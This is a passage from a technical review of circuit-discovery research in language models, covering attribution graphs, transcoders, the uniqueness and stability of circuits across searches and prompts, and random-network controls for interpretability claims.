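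Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The figure is their rough judgement of how often they learned something, not the share of graphs that passed a test. The published examples all come from the successful quarter, and the researchers say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

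The researchers checked the examples by intervening on Haiku itself. In one example, the prompt is about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model outputs "Austin". The graph shows Dallas features activating Texas features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also shows a more direct route from Dallas to the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it output "Sacramento".

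Lindsey and colleagues grouped and labelled the features before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. The swap is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the graph, because the researchers often had to push features well beyond their normal range. For instance, they suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value rather than to zero.

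Other mechanisms appeared less reliably. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for the rhyme word are sometimes active before the second line begins, and changing them at that point changes the word at the end of the line. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The graphs alone can't show whether Haiku doesn't always plan ahead or the transcoder has no features for some of the planned words.

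### Open models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared feature circuits across four sizes of Qwen3, using the same kind of transcoder for each. They studied a system that lets a language model remember facts between conversations. The system calls the model to extract facts ("write"), to decide whether to add a fact or to update, delete or keep a stored one ("manage"), and to answer questions from memory ("read").

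For each operation and model, they built 200 attribution graphs from prompts the model handled correctly and looked for features that recurred across them. They set the top ten features to zero on held-out prompts and measured how much the probability of the model's preferred token changed. The table shows the difference between this change and the change from removing random active features in the same layers. A larger number means the chosen features matter more.

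| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

The replacement model for the 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time, but the features selected for writing and reading had no detectable effect. Close agreement on the output didn't guarantee that the method would find features that mattered. The 98.7% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 50%, because Anthropic left out tokens that the original model predicted confidently.

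All three effects peak at 4 billion parameters. Mao and colleagues argue that the larger models still have the circuit but spread its work over more features. To support this, they removed 100 features instead of 10 for the write operation. This raised the effect only from 0.697 to 0.721 at 4 billion parameters, but from 0.224 to 0.358 at 8 billion and from 0.351 to 0.410 at 14 billion.

This explains part of the decline, but removing 100 features still has only half as much effect in the 8-billion-parameter model as in the 4-billion-parameter one. The rest of the effect could be spread over even more features or lie in the attention patterns, which the graphs hold fixed. Backup routes could also be taking over when features are removed. Because the experiment removes features from an otherwise intact model, it doesn't show whether those features could do the task alone.

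The circuits were still useful for finding which operation had caused a wrong answer. The researchers identified it correctly 76.2% of the time using the circuits, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the system's records.

### The cost of cross-layer transcoders

Mao and colleagues used per-layer transcoders. Cross-layer transcoders like Anthropic's are much harder to train because each feature needs separate output weights for every layer it writes to. *CLT-Forge*, the open-source library, has so far been tested only on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Its transcoders explain about 70% to 80% of the variation in these models' MLP outputs. The paper gives one range for both models, so it doesn't show whether the larger model was harder to reproduce.

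The transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B has about 20 billion parameters, while the model it explains has 1.2 billion. With the same number of features per layer, a transcoder for Llama-3.1 8B would need about 150 billion parameters. The training data also takes up a lot of storage. The activations of Llama-3.2-1B for 300 million tokens took up about 20 terabytes, or about 4 after compression.

Despite the extra computation, the resulting graph might be less faithful. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests these transcoders on a toy model that computes logical functions by a known series of steps. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step routes. Its output was still correct, but the graph left out the intermediate steps. The usual penalty on active features can encourage this, because the one-step routes can need fewer active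 features.

The evidence from real language models is preliminary. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. If the toy result carries over, cross-layer transcoders could have higher replacement scores partly because they leave out steps that the model takes. Deeper models could make the problem worse, since they have room for longer chains of steps that a transcoder can shorten.

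## Is there one circuit to find?

A faithful circuit may be only one of many that would have passed the same test. Researchers still tend to call their result "the" circuit for a task, as if there were only one to find. Whether they should depends on three properties:

- A circuit is unique if no very different subgraph of similar size does equally well.
- It is stable if the same search finds it again from new data or a new random start.
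- It is specific if it serves its own task and not others.

A search that always breaks ties the same way can return a stable circuit that isn't unique. A circuit can also be stable without being specific to one task, if it consists of parts that every task needs.

### Two subgraphs with the same score

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) gives a minimal example. The input x is 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy it into an OR gate, which gives the output. The table shows the output of the full network and of each possible circuit, with nodes outside the circuit set to 0. In the last two columns, x is 0 but an intervention forces one node to 1.

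| Circuit | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 0, A forced to 1 | x = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, three circuits match the network perfectly: node A alone, node B alone, and both together. The two single-node circuits tie for smallest. Swapping the nodes doesn't change the network, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie. Only the circuit with both nodes passes every intervention test. The researchers knew which interventions to try here, but finding the right ones is still an open problem in a large network, where a backup route may work only on some prompts.

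Testing for completeness would also reject A alone, which is why Hanna and colleagues expected faithful and complete circuits to be relatively unique.

### Nearly separate circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found circuits that meet both criteria and still have very little in common. They started from DiscoGP, a method that trains a mask for each edge and requires the circuit to do the task with all other edges set to zero. After one search, they ran another with an extra term in the loss:

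overlap penalty = λ × (sum of the keep probabilities of edges in the first circuit) / (number of edges in the graph)

The second search therefore avoids edges that the first one used, unless it needs them.

In GPT-2 small, the two circuits for indirect-object sentences have 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each ranks the right name higher on every test sentence, and removing either from the model lowers accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. They share 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges. On eight other tests, mostly of grammatical agreement, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

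The researchers then ran 20 searches per task. On indirect-object sentences, more than 6,500 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 20 appeared in every circuit, or 11 with the overlap penalty. They conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core and that the model contains many competing mechanisms for the task.

The 11 shared edges are better evidence for a core than this suggests. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and the 11 edges alone get more than 90% of the sentences right. Three of them form a path from the input through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output, and this path alone gets 86.7% right. When the researchers banned all three edges, DiscoGP couldn't find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy.

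Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that even this core isn't necessary. Removing any one of its edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, although removing any two lowers it to about 31%. They also split the sentences by the order of the names and, for each half, found circuits that work without the core. This second argument is weak because the right name is always in the same position within each half, so a circuit can succeed by copying the name in that position without detecting which name is repeated.

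Any circuit that contains the core will also pass the completeness test, whatever its other thousand edges do, because removing two of the core's edges is enough to break the model.

The three-edge path probably doesn't show how the intact model does the task either. In the intact model, head 10.7 is one of the two heads that work against the right answer. In the path, it receives only a value input, so nothing in the path determines where it attends. It may suppress every name in the sentence, which would put "Mary", the right answer, ahead because "John" occurs twice.

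Other search methods also gave varying results. Changing the order in which ACDC tests the heads within a layer produced circuits that averaged 353 edges but all shared only 174. EAP's circuits changed when only the names in the prompts changed. With Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 34% when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every token, and 6.4% when they only had to get the task right. Far more subgraphs can choose correctly between two names than can match the whole output.

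Chen, Jin and colleagues also prove that such alternatives must exist under certain assumptions. If the model is roughly linear near its normal operation, the evidence for an answer is a sum of contributions from separate edges. A large graph has so many subsets of edges that some very different ones must have almost the same sum. As long as the right answer scores clearly higher than the others, the small differences between these sums don't change which answer the model gives. The theorem shows that several faithful subgraphs exist, but not that the model uses them as separate mechanisms.

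### Different edges, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies similar variation and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict "D". The researchers sorted words into four bands by how common they are in the training data, and added a control that mixed all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

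Circuits differed in their edges whether they came from the same band or from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, adding the extra edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band they came from and 73.3 on the others. Edges that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by about 1 point.

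On their own, the edges found in all five conditions kept 71% of the circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models. The researchers also replaced the full model's internal state at the last word with its state from a prompt in another band. In the same four models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

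This negative result would mean little if the procedure couldn't detect real differences. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the procedure detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the two rules had an average overlap of only 0.21, and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

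Results on subject–verb agreement were similar, except that circuits in one of the five models did 1.9 points better on their own band. The study can't rule out specialisation at particular token positions, because ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all positions together.

The level of description also affects how faithful a circuit looks. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of each selected component, including edges the search didn't select. Under this test, the edges common to all five conditions scored 22 to 85 points higher than when tested alone. The test can therefore make circuits with different edges look equally faithful, because it restores connections that some of them lack.

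### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies find that a search returns one of many workable subgraphs. Chen, Jin and colleagues treat subgraphs with little overlap as competing mechanisms, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats them as different samples of the same computation. One researcher, Jingcheng Niu, worked on both studies.

Some of this disagreement comes from the definition of a core. An edge that a search finds 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of appearing in all 20 runs, so the set of edges shared by every run can be tiny even if the searches mostly agree. Counting edges that appeared in most conditions solved the same problem for the Pythia circuits. A majority vote over the 20 GPT-2 circuits would be a fairer comparison, preferably without the overlap penalty, which is designed to make the searches find different edges.

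The studies also provide different kinds of evidence. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* compares circuits' edges and accuracy but doesn't test whether two circuits compute the answer in the same way. The Pythia study does test this, but on a copying task that, according to the paper, has only one mechanism. It also doesn't search for circuits that are as different as possible.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* lists three possible sources of variation. The search may be noisy, several small subgraphs may represent the same function, or the model may have independent routes to the answer. The study's results support the first two but leave the third open. The GPT-2 results don't settle it either, because a subgraph that works with everything else set to zero shows only that a route can work. There is strong evidence that edges aren't unique, but much weaker evidence that one task has many separate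 mechanisms.

### Components recur, but neurons are specific

Li and Subramani tested stability across individual prompts, which they call consistency, together with specificity. They used six tasks, including addition, indirect-object sentences and science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of nodes as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of these. They then calculated:

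reuse = the average share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by removing another task's circuit

If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points and removing the other circuits lowers it by 55 on average, the specificity gap is 5 points. The table gives median reuse and the average specificity gap.

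| Nodes | Method | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are stable but barely specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit does almost as much damage to a task as removing its own, largely because the circuits contain the same MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2 3B, 17 components are in all six task circuits, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are heads. One of these heads mostly attends to the token that marks the beginning of the text, a behavior that isn't specific to any task.

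Even components that belong to only one of two tasks' circuits usually aren't specific to that task. The exception was addition, where removing the components found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

Neuron circuits have the opposite problem. Removing one mainly damages its own task, although removing the circuit for indirect-object sentences had no effect on that task. But the neurons vary greatly from prompt to prompt. These models have between 229,000 and 350,000 MLP neurons, so the top 10% for one prompt is roughly 23,000 to 35,000 neurons, of which only about 1,000 are typically in the task circuit. Reuse was also much lower for neurons than for components at every other circuit size tested.

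Li and Subramani also tested features from sparse autoencoders in Gemma-2 2B and found them only slightly more consistent than neurons. The specificity gap was similar too, at 28.3% of the model's original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. So far, finer graphs have made circuits more specific but much less stable, though the feature result comes from one model and one set of autoencoders.

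### One dataset can contain several mechanisms

Prompts for the same task may also need different circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* examines the usual assumption that a task has a single mechanism. The study first mixed two tasks on purpose, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model outputs the contents of one box.

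One experiment used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1 8B and kept the top 5% of edges. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found from an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% were in neither.

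So a circuit can combine two mechanisms without its faithfulness score showing it. This circuit was easily large enough to do so, since 5% of the model's edges is about 80,000.

The researchers then looked for the same problem within tasks. They made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the number of people in an indirect-object sentence or the position of the box in the question. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each pair of variants, they checked whether each variant's circuit was about as faithful on the other variant as the other's own circuit. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

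The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms within a task. The other failures are harder to interpret. When deciding whether a drop was large enough to count, the researchers allowed for noise in the test prompts but not for differences between repeated searches. A circuit could fail on another variant because the search happened to leave out an edge that the shared mechanism needs there. Finding several circuits for each variant, as the Pythia study did for each frequency band, would help distinguish such search differences from separate mechanisms.

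Edge overlap doesn't help much to predict which pairs transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer.

### Single prompts, clusters and repeated runs

One response is to find a separate circuit for each prompt, as *Query Circuits* (September 2025) does. Franco and colleagues did the same in February 2026, with edges that follow singular vectors. Their circuits for indirect-object sentences fell into families that largely matched the sentence templates. As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes, they also found that a name-mover head can receive quite different signals under different templates while doing the same job. Two circuits can therefore share a component that works differently in each.

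A circuit for one prompt can't mix the mechanisms of several prompts, but even more circuits may fit one prompt than fit many. Méloux and colleagues show that when some circuit passes every test exactly, removing tests never shrinks the set of circuits that pass. Matching the model on one prompt involves far fewer tests than matching it on a thousand.

Clustering is a compromise between a circuit for each prompt and one for the whole task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* proposes this procedure:

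1. Score every edge on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these lists to 20 numbers per prompt and group similar prompts.
4. Find one circuit for each group.

In GPT-2 small, this perfectly separated indirect-object prompts from sequence-completion prompts without using the labels. It also mostly separated the seven pairs of variants whose circuits didn't transfer in either direction. Between 87% and 100% of the prompts were in a group dominated by their own variant, compared with 50% for random groups.

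The circuits for these groups were less clear-cut. For four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly explained different variants, but even random groups showed a boundary for two of the seven. For the other three, clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also specified in advance how many variants the procedure should find in each task. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, which seems right.

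Combining repeated searches addresses a different problem, the noise in each search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three runs, or at least five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. In the largest Pythia model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three runs on the same band, yet the circuits worked equally well on one another's test prompts. The paper reports a gain of about 5 percentage points from combining runs. The text attributes this gain to majority voting, but a summary table attributes it to keeping every edge found in any run, so it is unclear which method produced it.

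The choice could matter when a model has interchangeable routes. Suppose four routes work equally well and each run finds one of them at random. Each route then appears in about a quarter of the runs, so a majority vote would usually discard all four and leave a broken circuit. Keeping every edge found in any run would preserve the routes, but it would also keep all the spurious edges.

### Explanations of random networks

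Searches can also find structure where there is nothing to explain. Méloux and colleagues take their title from an experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. Under the standard analysis of the time, some brain regions appeared to respond to the people's emotions. An interpretability method makes the same error if it gives a convincing explanation of a neural network with random weights.

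*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that sparse autoencoders often get similar interpretability and reconstruction scores whether the Pythia model has trained or random weights. Méloux and colleagues tested probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations, on the language model BERT. Probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT. The words in a review already carry much of the information about its sentiment, and random processing preserves it.

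These experiments don't involve circuits. The evidence on circuits comes from earlier work on very small networks, where researchers could test every possible explanation. They found many that were incompatible with each other, even in random networks.

Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They first have to state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they measure error. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, researchers should report all of them. More data doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the tied explanations answer every question equally well.

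They also propose comparing each result with those from B randomised networks:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If one of 20 randomised networks matches the real score, p is 2/21, or about 0.10. If none does, p is 1/21, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05.

They suggest several controls:

- randomise all the weights but keep the architecture
- reset the weights of only one block
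- rotate the model's internal vectors at random
- shuffle the labels
- use a partly trained version of the model

Different controls test different things, so researchers should say which they used. They should also report how much the result varies between random seeds, datasets and types of intervention. Several of the controls need at most one extra run of the model.

Circuit studies more often compare a circuit with random subgraphs of the same model. All 75 Pythia circuits beat 100 random subgraphs of the same size. This shows that the search found better edges than random selection would give, but it doesn't rule out that the search would also find a circuit in a network with no mechanism for the task.

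Fully random networks could be hard to use for testing that, because they don't score the right name consistently higher, so the usual faithfulness formula would divide by a number close to zero. KL divergence avoids the division, but if a random network's output hardly depends on the names, almost any subgraph would reproduce it. Resetting one block or using a partly trained model may give a more useful comparison, because the network could still do some of the task.
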